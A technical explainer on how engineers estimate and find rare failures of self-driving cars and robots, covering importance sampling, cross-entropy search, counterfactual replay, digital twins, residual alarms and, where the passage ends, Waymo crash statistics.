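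In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took just over 26 hours to run 2,000 simulations of a commercial self-driving truck's planner. At that rate, 100 million runs would take about 150 years, or about eight weeks on 1,000 machines, and all of them would have to be repeated for each new software version.

### Importance sampling

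Engineers can draw scenarios from a different distribution $q(x)$ that produces more failures, then correct for having done so. Let $\mathbf 1_F(x)$ be 1 if the controller fails in scenario $x$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p = \int \mathbf 1_F(x)\,p_0(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf 1_F(x)\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx .$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, so the estimate is

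$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1_F(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)} .$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and that the truck hits it one time in 100 and has no other collisions. The collision probability is therefore one in a million per trip. An engineer simulates a sharp cut-in in half her runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs she sees about 100 collisions, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. Without the extra cut-ins, she would need about 100 million runs to get the same precision.

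The estimate can be badly wrong if $q$ gives too little probability to some kind of failure. Each ordinary trip in the example has a weight of about 2, so if the truck can also crash on an ordinary trip, one such crash among the 20,000 runs would raise the estimate a hundredfold. If no such crash occurs in those runs, the estimate will be too low, and the error will not be visible in the results.

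### The cross-entropy method

The ideal $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to their likelihood under the base model. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single run would give $p$ exactly. But constructing this distribution requires already knowing $p$, so the cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds.

1. Run a batch of scenarios drawn from the base model.
2. Score each run by how close it came to failure, for instance by the shortest time to collision.
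3. Keep the most dangerous 1% of runs, or all the failures if they make up more than 1%.
4. Weight the kept runs by $p_0/q$ and fit a new sampling distribution to them. The best fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is closely related to cross-entropy.
5. Draw the next batch from the new distribution and repeat. Once failures are common, draw a fresh final batch and calculate the weighted estimate.

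Suppose a robot's camera sometimes loses sight of an obstacle. The dropouts last 0.1 seconds on average, with longer ones exponentially less likely, and the robot crashes if one lasts more than 1.38 seconds. That happens about once in a million dropouts. In the first batch, the longest 1% last over 0.46 seconds and average 0.56, so the second batch uses dropouts that average 0.56 seconds. About 8% of those cause a crash, and the weighted average of the ones that do is 1.48 seconds. With that as the new average, 39% of runs end in a crash, and a final batch of about 1,850 runs estimates the crash probability with a relative error of 10%.

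Real scenarios have far more than one variable, which reduces the savings. Earlier studies of automated cars had applied the method to simple lane changes and car-following. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) extended it to complete driving software, including perception and control. The base model came from US government videos of traffic on Interstate 80 in California. One neural network learned to imitate the recorded drivers while a second learned to tell the imitations from the recordings. The team trained several imitators and used the differences among them to represent the variety of human drivers.

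Each run put the tested car among five others on 2 kilometres of highway. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 of the numbers that determined how the other five drove. It came to favor scenarios in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Dangerous events were 2 to 20 times as frequent as in plain sampling.

The first car tested used lidar, which measures distances with a laser. These estimates are for the rarest event in the comparison, a time to collision of 0.14 seconds or less.

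| Method | Runs in the estimate | Dangerous events per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

Judging by the standard errors, the 100,000 cross-entropy runs gave an estimate about as precise as 250,000 plain runs would have. However, the search had already used 500,000 runs to find its sampling distribution, so 600,000 plain runs would have given a better estimate. The method did save runs for the second car, which drove mainly by camera. In that case the search took 20,000 runs, and the 50,000 that followed gave roughly the same precision as 300,000 plain ones.

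Subset simulation is an alternative that splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million failure can become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Each later step starts from runs that completed the previous one. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners say they already use similar techniques, but that these are limited in scenarios with many variables.

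### Finding failures and estimating their probability

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Many recent searches do only the first or second, and readers can easily mistake the share of their runs that failed for a crash rate.

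In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) started from 143 crashes between passenger cars in China. The most common type was a rear-end collision, which he described by the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and the front car's braking. Dividing each variable's range into steps and combining them gave 60,480 scenarios. Baidu's Apollo driving software controlled the rear car.

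The search changes one of the four values to get a nearby untested scenario, then runs it. If the new scenario is more dangerous, the search always continues from there. It sometimes continues from a safer one too, to avoid getting stuck among similar crashes, but does so less often as it goes on. It also becomes more likely to make changes that have led to danger before.

Of the new search's 11,000 tests, 23.02% ended in a crash, compared with 4.37% for random testing and 13.47% for a genetic algorithm. The paper also reports that the new search covered 96.83% of the crash scenarios that any of the methods found. That total should be the same for every method, but the coverage figures imply about 2,600 scenarios for the new search and 1,900 for the others, so the crash rates are the safer comparison.

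Neither 23.02% nor 4.37% is the probability that Apollo will crash, because even the random tests treated all combinations in the grid as equally likely, whereas real drivers follow at some gaps and speeds much more often than others. Many failures can also come from only a few faults. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

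Warner and colleagues tested a stronger planner, which the trucking company Torc Robotics uses. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, the collision rate under this error model is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. A simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of its runs.

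The team then tried two guided searches. Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose the position errors, rewarding it for collisions and for errors that are likely under the base model. The other search repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its own samples.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Computing cost per collision found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
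| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Generative model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The generative model found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and involved much likelier errors. Adaptive stress testing mostly found variations on one pattern. Warner and colleagues averaged groups of similar failures to get typical error patterns, and found that errors in forward distance mattered more than sideways errors. Engineers can use this finding to improve the perception software, but neither search estimates how often the truck would crash.

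### Errors in the base model

An estimated probability is only as accurate as the base model. The frequencies in that model usually come from real-world data or expert knowledge, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises rare-event simulation for commonly assuming simplified random models.

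Suppose sharp cut-ins happen on one real trip in 1,000, but the base model produces them on one in 10,000. The truck can also come upon a stopped vehicle, and the model produces that event at the correct frequency.

| Situation | Real frequency per million trips | Frequency in the model | Chance of a collision | Real collisions per million trips | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-in | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 |
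| Stopped vehicle | 200 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 12 | 3 |

The estimated contribution from cut-ins is a tenth of its true value, so more runs only bring the total closer to 3, when the correct figure is 12. The engineer would also fix the wrong problem first, because stopped vehicles appear to cause twice as many collisions as cut-ins when they really cause a fifth as many. If she later discovers the mistake from traffic records, she can correct the total by multiplying the weights of the cut-in runs by ten, without running the simulator again.

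In the truck study, Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution of sensor errors rather than measuring it. They chose a bell-shaped distribution whose spread grows with distance, and treated it as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would produce. Their method scores the error at each moment separately, which implies that successive errors are independent. If so, the probability of 20 errors in a row in the same direction is about one in 500,000. A slightly misaligned sensor would produce such runs constantly, so the model could greatly underestimate the probability of a common fault.

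O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when the base model is accurate, but add that the search can still find dangerous scenarios efficiently when the model is wrong. An engineer can therefore use a rough base model to find faults to fix, but needs an accurate one to estimate a crash rate for a safety case.

### Rerunning a failure from just before it happened

Some generated collisions provide little evidence about the controller because no driver could have avoided them. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) use counterfactual simulation to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. After each collision, they rewind the simulation by 2 seconds, a figure based on human reaction times, and change only the tested car's plan.

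They first try up to 100 combinations of the planner's settings. If none avoids the collision, a different driving policy takes over. At each moment, it considers 30 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated chance of a crash. The other cars can react to the change because their driving policies run again from the same moment.

The team ran 15,000 tests in each of two junction scenes, using 50 different driving styles for the other cars.

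| Scene | Collisions | Avoided with other settings | Avoided only by the other policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across the path | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

In one avoidable collision, the car in front stopped suddenly in a turn. The tested car braked, then accelerated into it because the planner checked too narrow an angle ahead. A wider angle would have prevented this collision, but it might change the car's behaviour in other scenarios, so engineers would have to repeat the other tests before adopting it.

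The "not avoided" cases might still have been avoidable with a better policy, or if the car had slowed down more than 2 seconds earlier. In some of them, though, another car had left its course and driven straight at the tested one.

Warner and colleagues use a quicker test, which counts a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. They classify four of the generative model's nine collisions as unavoidable. But on average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The required braking will also pass the limit if a planner brakes too late, so the test may count some collisions as unavoidable that the planner could have prevented by braking earlier.

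### Changing what nearby vehicles do

Engineers can also keep the tested car's policy fixed and change how the other drivers behave. In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) do this before a car acts, to check whether its decision depends on the other drivers behaving as expected. Their car had to merge onto a highway using a learned policy. After training, it collided in 48% of attempts and succeeded in 32%.

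For each nearby vehicle, the program makes three copies of the current scene. In one the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, in another it holds its speed, and in the third it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, ignoring everything around it. The program simulates each copy for 1 second. If the share of copies that end in a collision exceeds a set limit, a conventional lane-following program drives instead.

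With a limit of zero, the learned policy ran 76% of the time. The car reached its goal in almost all of 250 test drives and had no collisions. Those drives were simulated too, and 250 drives without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 1.2%. The check is also fairly mild, because it changes one vehicle at a time and looks only 1 second ahead, and a driver in an emergency brakes several times harder than 2 metres per second squared.

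### Hazardous behaviour in a robot workcell

In a factory, unpredictable behavior often comes from workers. Safety standards require the hazard analysis of a shared workplace to consider workers' mistakes as well as the intended procedure. Analysts mostly rely on experience and checklists to do this. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes an automated search for dangerous mistakes.

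In their example, a worker fetches parts for a robot arm, and a driverless vehicle carries the finished parts away. The worker has four possible actions (walk to the other station, pick up, wait and put down) and performs six per cycle, which allows $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences. With five walking speeds and a five-by-five grid of places to put the part, there are 512,000 possible behaviours, too many to simulate in full.

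The program first rejects impossible sequences, such as putting down a part that the worker has not picked up. It then gives priority to sequences that are only a few basic errors away from the correct one. A basic error is inserting, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring ones. For the most promising sequences, it adjusts the walking speed and placement to increase the risk score

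$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the robot moves slower than a set speed, typically 250 mm/s} \\ e^{-d} & \text{if it moves faster, at distance } d \text{ from the worker} \\ 1 + F/F_{\max} & \text{if it moves faster and touches the worker with force } F. \end{cases}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the permitted force for the part of the body concerned. Any fast contact therefore scores higher than any near miss, which guides the search before it has found a collision. Scoring slow movement as zero is a weakness, because a slow robot can still trap a hand against a table, and the score does not guide the search towards such cases.

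An earlier version, in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020), exposed hazards in a simulated industrial cell. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, 2021), a simulated person instead learns from rewards to provoke unsafe situations. None of these searches estimates how often people get hurt, which would require counts of real mistakes. Two sequences can each differ from the correct one by a single error, even if workers make one of those errors daily and the other once in a career.

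### False alarms and tests on hardware

A search keeps any scenario that raises the danger score, whether the cause is a fault in the controller or a flaw in the simulated physics. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call simulated failures that do not recur in reality false alarms, which waste engineers' time. They use "false confidence" for the opposite problem, which puts people in danger because the simulator fails to show failures that the real system would have.

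Unrealistic traffic is one source of false alarms. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* finds that pushing simulated vehicles to extremes, regardless of what the tested car can handle, gives highly erroneous results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each scenario in three simulators and accepts only failures that occur in all three. This removes failures caused by one simulator's errors, but not those caused by errors all three share. It also discards a real failure if only one simulator models the physics behind it.

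A direct way to check simulated failures is to repeat them on a real robot. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm fail, then 3D-printed some of the altered objects. They tested a policy that plugs in a USB connector with two altered plugs, 40 times each.

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
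|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% |
| First altered shape | 25% | 22.5% |
| Second altered shape | 45% | 55% |

In grasping tests with 20 trials per shape, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. Further training in simulation on the altered plugs raised real success to 90% and 82.5%. These failures were not false alarms. But Goel and colleagues printed only shapes that had failed in simulation, so their trials could not reveal failures that the simulator missed.

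In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested both kinds of error. They used a small rover that follows a taped track by camera, and a search that adds patches of noise to the camera image to make the rover leave the track. They chose 60 noise patterns, half of which had caused failures in simulation, and ran each one once on the real rover. They compared each real run with two simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons.

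| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The simulator was good at finding real failures but almost useless for ruling them out. Its failure predictions were right 95% of the time, but the real rover left the track in 47% of the comparisons where the simulator predicted a safe run.

The difference between the tracks may explain part of this result. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, where a disturbed rover has less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether their results would hold on another layout, and they attribute the real rover's earlier failures to the tighter track. The track shape could also account for some of the 28 missed failures, which they attribute to possible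 mismatches in factors such as friction, lighting and camera behaviour. Repeating the 60 tests in a simulated copy of the U-shaped track would separate the two explanations.

In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers who test industrial mobile robots recognised the generated failures as ones they had seen in their own robots, but worried about sensor noise, moving obstacles and the simulator's overly simple shapes. One of them would still retest the robot "in the real world".

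## Trials in which the world departs from the calibrated twin

A search can vary only what the simulator already contains. Engineers can test conditions outside those limits by changing the real scene and leaving the simulation as it was. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports tests of a robot that had learned in simulation to pick up and lift objects. When the real table stood 6 millimetres higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials with a rigid gripper and made a safety stop in 53.3%. With a compliant gripper, which gives when something presses on it, the robot lifted the object in 63.3% of trials and made a safety stop in 16.7%.

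The policy was trained in a rigid-body simulation with domain randomization and a curriculum that made the task harder in stages. Only the real robot had the soft parts, so the improvement came from the hardware, not from better training.

The percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. If so, safety stops fell from 16 to 5 (95% confidence interval for the drop, roughly 14 to 59 percentage points) and lifts rose from 11 to 19 (interval for the rise, about 2 to 51 points). The evidence for fewer stops is therefore stronger than the evidence for more lifts. If no trial counted as both a lift and a stop, the remaining failures rose from three to six. Some trials that would have ended in a hard contact may have become harmless misses.

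### Why a soft gripper can replace a better model

A gripper that meets the table too early keeps pushing towards a target below the surface. If the target is a distance $e$ too low, and the arm and gripper act like two springs in a row with stiffnesses $k_a$ and $k_g$, the contact force is

$$F = \frac{e}{1/k_a + 1/k_g}.$$

In an invented example, a robot arm has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre and a safety stop at 30 newtons. With a perfectly rigid gripper, a 6-millimetre error in the assumed height of the table produces a force of 120 newtons, and the robot stops for any error above 1.5 millimetres. A gripper with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre reduces the force to 11 newtons and raises the tolerable error to 16.5 millimetres, so an engineer can measure the table's height with a ruler.

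The same laboratory had already built a whole hand on this principle, with silicone strips around the fingers and wrist and springs in the joints. Junge and Hughes (2025) report that it grasped 24 differently shaped items with a 93% success rate, and they attribute this to the hand passively adapting to each object. In EPFL's *Robotic hand moves objects with human-like grasps*, Junge compares this with people, who need little outside information to grasp something because their hands are soft.

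Software can supply compliance too. In *TDC* (2026), a policy learns in simulation which directions the robot should yield in. An operator then sets the stiffness and target force on the real robot, because those depend on contact dynamics that the simulation gets wrong. A controller combines the learned directions with the operator's settings.

If a robot is given a compliant gripper but its twin still has a rigid one, the twin would predict many safety stops that the real robot no longer makes, and contact forces that are too high. Before using the twin to estimate injuries, engineers would have to model the soft parts and fit that model to measurements.

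### Correcting a twin while the robot runs

A soft gripper can compensate for an error of several millimetres, but if someone has moved a box by 20 centimetres, the twin needs new data. A synchronised twin repeats four steps many times a second.

1. Predict. The physics program advances the simulated objects by one time step.
2. Compare. The computer draws the scene as the cameras should see it and measures the difference from the real images.
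3. Correct. It applies virtual forces that push the simulated objects towards their observed positions.
4. Repeat from the corrected state.

In *GaussTwin*, small spheres represent each object's physical shape, and the fuzzy ellipsoids of Gaussian splatting, attached to the spheres, represent its appearance. The program looks for the single movement $T$ of the whole object that best matches the drawn images to the real ones. The force on sphere $i$ is then

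$$f_i = \frac{K_p}{N_i}\sum_j \big(T(\mu_j)-\mu_j\big),$$

where $\mu_j$ are the centres of the $N_i$ ellipsoids attached to it and $K_p$ sets the strength of the correction. The loop runs 25 times a second. Of the 40 milliseconds in each cycle, 24 go to separating the object from the background.

*Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025) runs a similar loop 60 times a second but reverses the usual roles of robot and twin. The policy controls only the simulated arm, and the real arm copies its joint angles. Camera images are used to correct the simulated objects, so the policy receives the same kind of input in deployment as in training. The task was to push a T-shaped block into a marked position, and each success rate was measured over 60 real trials. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations with the real robot succeeded about 57% of the time. Adding 30 simulated demonstrations,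 chosen to cover situations where the policy got stuck, raised this to 80%.

When the team turned the correction off and ran only the simulation, four checkpoints ranked in the same order as on the real robot, though the success rates could differ. A simulated run counted as a success when the policy's own estimate of its progress exceeded 0.9, so an overconfident policy could score too high.

Correcting the twin from camera images can also fail. Abou-Chakra and colleagues trained one policy entirely on simulated demonstrations that passed too close to the block. When the policy ran on the real robot, the simulated pusher hit the block while the real one missed it. The physics program does not let solid objects overlap, so the virtual forces could not move the simulated block back to where the cameras saw it, and tracking failures rose markedly. The policy gets the block's position only from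 the simulation, so it would keep acting on the wrong position. People who gave demonstrations with the real robot attached could see when the simulation stopped matching the real scene, and they learned to leave more room and slow down near the block.

*GaussTwin* compares its tracking with that of its own version of Real-is-Sim, using motion-capture markers to measure the true positions. A person steered a robot arm that pushed objects around a table for 30 to 40 seconds at a time.

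| Task | Average error, Real-is-Sim method | Average error, *GaussTwin* |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing one object | 3.49 cm, 18° | 0.43 cm, 3° |
| Knocking over a standing block | 0.99 cm, 5° | 0.70 cm, 3° |
| Pushing several objects | 4.06 cm, 19° | 0.85 cm, 8° |

Separating the object from the background accounted for most of the improvement. With that step alone, the error for a single object was 0.60 cm, and every method without it lost track of the object. Rotation errors stayed fairly large with several objects because some, such as a mug and a Rubik's cube, look much the same from different sides. The team left out two recorded tasks, pushing a deformable object and picking one up, because the simulated physics differed too much from the recordings for a reliable evaluation. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the correction works when the physics is badly wrong.

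Neither method changes the twin's physical parameters. Abou-Chakra and colleagues set mass and friction once, and the correction then moves only the objects. A twin can therefore show the present accurately and still forecast badly. Imagine a box on a tilted tray. The twin's friction coefficient is too high, so the simulated box stays still, while the real one slides at 50 millimetres per second. At 25 updates a second, the real box moves 2 millimetres between updates. If each correction closes 30% of the gap $g$, the gap settles where

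$$g = 0.7\,g + 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \approx 6.7 \text{ mm}$$

just before each correction and 4.7 millimetres just after. On the screen the twin looks synchronised. But a forecast for one second ahead starts 4.7 millimetres behind and leaves the box there, so it is wrong by about 55 millimetres. If the robot plans to put a cup beside the box, it needs the forecast.

### Obstacles that move

In *SyncTwin*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a synchronised twin helps a robot arm avoid moving obstacles. Before work starts, the system builds a model of each familiar object from five to ten photographs, which takes one to two minutes of processing. During work, a depth camera tracks the objects from one side, and the stored models fill in the sides it cannot see. A planner recalculates the arm's path ten times a second.

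The team used four boxes as obstacles, with 20 trials per box in each condition. A trial scored 1 for no contact, 0.8 for a light touch that did not move the box, and 0 for a collision.

| Obstacle's motion | Average score, stored model | Average score, unfamiliar box |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating on the spot | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| Entering the arm's path at 0.2 m/s | 78.8% | 71.5% |
| Entering the arm's path at 0.5 m/s | 44.5% | 35.8% |

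With unfamiliar rotating boxes, a competing method that divides space into small cubes scored 50.3%. The twin was clearly better at slow speeds, but at 0.5 metres per second (about a third of walking pace), most trials with unfamiliar boxes ended in a collision. The scoring is also lenient for a safety test, since even a light touch would count as a contact if the obstacle were a person's face.

Delay explains part of the decline. For an unfamiliar object, 185 milliseconds pass between the camera image and the updated twin, and up to 100 more before the next plan begins. In that time an obstacle can move up to 6 centimetres at 0.2 metres per second, 14 centimetres at 0.5, and 40 centimetres at a walking speed of 1.4. The planner also assumes each obstacle will stay where it is. Huang and colleagues attribute the collisions at 0.5 metres per second mainly to slow perception, the lack of motion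 prediction and lag in the arm.

Stored models cut the update delay to 74 milliseconds but raised the score by only 7 to 9 points at every speed. Faster cameras alone would probably not solve the problem. A planner that assumed each obstacle would keep its current velocity might do better against steady movement, but not against a sudden turn, which the team did not test.

### Look-ahead checking

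In look-ahead checking, a twin simulates a robot's possible next actions and blocks those that end in harm. An early form is the "consequence engine" that the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues put inside small mobile robots. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes it as a simulator containing the robot, its surroundings and a copy of its controller. The engine runs alongside the normal controller and can rule out an action or recommend another. *Experiments in artificial culture* reports that it typically tested 30 actions every half second, simulating each one 10 seconds into the future. If the simulations run one after another, they must go 600 times faster than real time, which is possible only with a simple model.

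In one experiment, a robot with the engine drove down a corridor among five robots that stood in for people. It assumed that each would keep its direction and speed unless something was in the way. The robot travelled slightly farther, but the chance of another robot coming too close fell to zero.

In a second experiment, two robots with the engine approached each other. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would go straight, and both turned the same way, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past each other.

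In other trials, the robot protected a second robot that stood in for a human and was heading for danger. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that the first robot could choose to collide with the "human" to keep it from falling into a hole. In five trials with humanoid robots, the first robot reliably left its path to intercept the second.

These checks simulate each action with one set of physical values. Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction*, use a range instead. If $\theta$ stands for the uncertain mass, friction and centre of mass in scene $s$, and $\Phi$ measures the harm or instability that follows from action $a$, they estimate

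$$U(a \mid s) = \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid s)}\big[\Phi(s,a,\theta)\big] \approx \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Phi(s,a,\theta^{(m)}).$$

When a robot places an object, $\Phi$ is the extra motion that releasing the object causes. A stack that stands with the most likely centre of mass may topple with a slightly different one, and averaging $\Phi$ over the possible centres of mass would reflect this.

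Computing time limits how many values the system can try. Its final check before releasing an object covers seven positions with three sets of values each, and takes 0.55 seconds. If a fifth of the plausible values would make the stack fall, three random draws miss all of them 51% of the time. A full map of safe and unsafe positions takes 4.4 minutes. In the full system, a vision-language model estimates the ranges of plausible values from the objects' appearance, so the true values for a hollow brick that looks solid might fall outside them. Hu and colleagues describe how the twin could narrow the ranges using the result of each action, but they have not yet built this step.

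A blocked action also leaves the robot with a task it cannot do. Sun and colleagues ran a virtual arm one episode ahead of the real one, then replaced a small obstacle with a larger one. The virtual run ended in a collision, and the policy had to retrain for 150,000 steps, which took about two hours when four training runs shared a graphics card. In three further simulated scenes, the old policies failed every test. Retraining with complete demonstrations brought average success to 83% with an added pillar and 67% with a moved goal, but only 17% with a tall box.

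The preview also accounts only for what is in the simulation. The object detector was trained on 400 images of that workspace, and the system assumes that everything stands directly on the table. If the detector missed an unfamiliar object, that object would not appear in the twin, and the preview would show no collision with it.

### Prediction errors as an alarm

Synchronised twins use the difference between prediction and observation to correct themselves. Engineers can also use it to stop the robot. The residual is the size of that difference,

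$$r_t = \lVert y_t - \hat y_t \rVert,$$

where $y_t$ is the observation and $\hat y_t$ is the value that the twin predicted before its correction. The alarm sounds when $r_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. A low threshold causes false alarms, because cameras and simulations are never exact, and a high one misses real departures.

The tracking errors in *GaussTwin* give a realistic noise level. For a single pushed object, they averaged 4.3 millimetres with a standard deviation of 1.7. This example assumes that residuals without a departure follow a bell-shaped distribution with these values, and that a departure raises the average to 9 millimetres with the same spread. The results below are for 25 checks a second.

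| Threshold | False alarms per normal check | False alarms per hour | Chance that one check misses the departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 15.9% | 14,300 | 4% |
| 8 mm | 1.5% | 1,330 | 28% |
| 10 mm | 0.04% | 36 | 72% |

Even at the highest threshold, false alarms would stop the robot every couple of minutes. Averaging the residual over one second helps most when successive errors are independent. The standard deviation of the average is then a fifth of that of a single residual, and a 6-millimetre threshold gives one false alarm in about 1,000 hours while almost never missing the departure. But tracking errors tend to persist. If each lasts half a second, one second contains only two independent values, and the same threshold gives about 280 false alarms an hour. Raising it to 8 millimetres reduces them to about four an hour but misses the departure in a fifth of the one-second averages.

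Averaging also takes time. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 25 centimetres while the alarm collects a second of data. There is time for a long average when the change is gradual, as when a gear wears, but not when a hand enters the workspace.

The residual for the box on the tray depends on the length of the forecast. From one update to the next, it is only 6.7 millimetres, which an alarm set at 10 millimetres would usually miss. When each observation is compared with a forecast made one second earlier, the residual is about 55 millimetres. Normal errors are also larger for longer forecasts, so engineers would have to set a separate threshold for each length.

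Two kinds of trial can measure how well an alarm works. To estimate the false alarm rate, engineers run the robot normally and count false alarms. If there are none in 30 hours, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 10 hours. To estimate the miss rate, engineers have to stage departures, for instance by adding weights or wetting the floor. If the alarm catches them all, the same rule gives an upper limit on the miss rate, but only for departures like those staged. Engineers also need to know how often real departures happen, because this affects what share of alarms are false. If there is one departure in 100 hours and a false alarm every 10, ten of every eleven alarms are false even if the alarm catches every departure, and staff may start ignoring them.

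### Three kinds of departure

Correction, alarms and tolerant hardware work against different changes in the world.

| Departure | Correction from cameras | Alarm | Tolerant hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known parameter leaves its fitted range, such as friction on a wet floor | Keeps positions accurate, but forecasts stay wrong until someone refits the parameter | Works if the motion changes enough | Absorbs small errors in position and force |
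| A known object behaves in a new way, such as a person turning back | Follows the object after a delay | Sounds only after the new movement has begun | Softens slow contacts |
| The twin has no variable for the cause, such as a snagged cable | May adjust the wrong thing | Works if the cause changes something that the robot measures | Helps only if the result is a contact at the soft part |

The height of the raised table was a known parameter that differed from its usual value. A camera could have measured the new height, and the soft gripper made the measurement less important. A change in friction is harder to detect because a camera can't measure it directly. The robot has to infer it from movement, as in the bench experiments, and by then it may already be carrying the object. Simulating a wide range of friction values beforehand protects against this late detection if the true value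 lies within the range.

When a known object behaves in a new way, the main problem is time. The twin had correct models of the boxes in *SyncTwin* and of the approaching robot in Winfield's corridor, but the planners expected them to stay still or go straight on. Soft parts reduce the harm when correction comes too late, up to a point. If a moving mass $m$ hits something through a spring of stiffness $k$ at speed $v$, the peak force is

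$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{km}.$$

With a 4-kilogram mass behind the springs of the earlier example, the force of a contact at 0.25 metres per second peaks at 71 newtons for the rigid gripper and 21 newtons for the soft one. At 1 metre per second, the soft gripper reaches 85 newtons, more than the rigid one at the lower speed. A soft gripper therefore still needs a speed limit near people.

The running ANYmal's twin had no variable for the battery limit that slowed the real robot. An alarm that compared their speeds would have detected the difference without a battery model. Automatic refitting could have made matters worse. If it could change only friction, it would raise friction until the simulated robot ran as slowly as the real one, and the twin would then be wrong at low speeds, where the battery can supply enough power.

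Some harms produce no residual. Suppose a serving robot carries scalding soup, and its twin models the bowl's weight but no temperatures. The robot can drive and stop exactly as predicted and still burn a child by handing them the bowl.

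## Deployed robots: fleet statistics and unforeseen incidents

Accident records can reveal harms that a digital twin leaves out, such as a child being scalded when the twin doesn't model temperature. Robots in service encounter real situations as often as they occur, so their records need no base model and no correction for a simulator's errors. The largest such records come from driverless taxis. Waymo's are the most useful because Waymo, unlike its competitors, publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver.

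### Crash rates in Waymo's fleet

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Raw crash counts would have been misleading because, for most of the study period, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicate records, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes.

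They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and in 64 of those the car was driving without human supervision.

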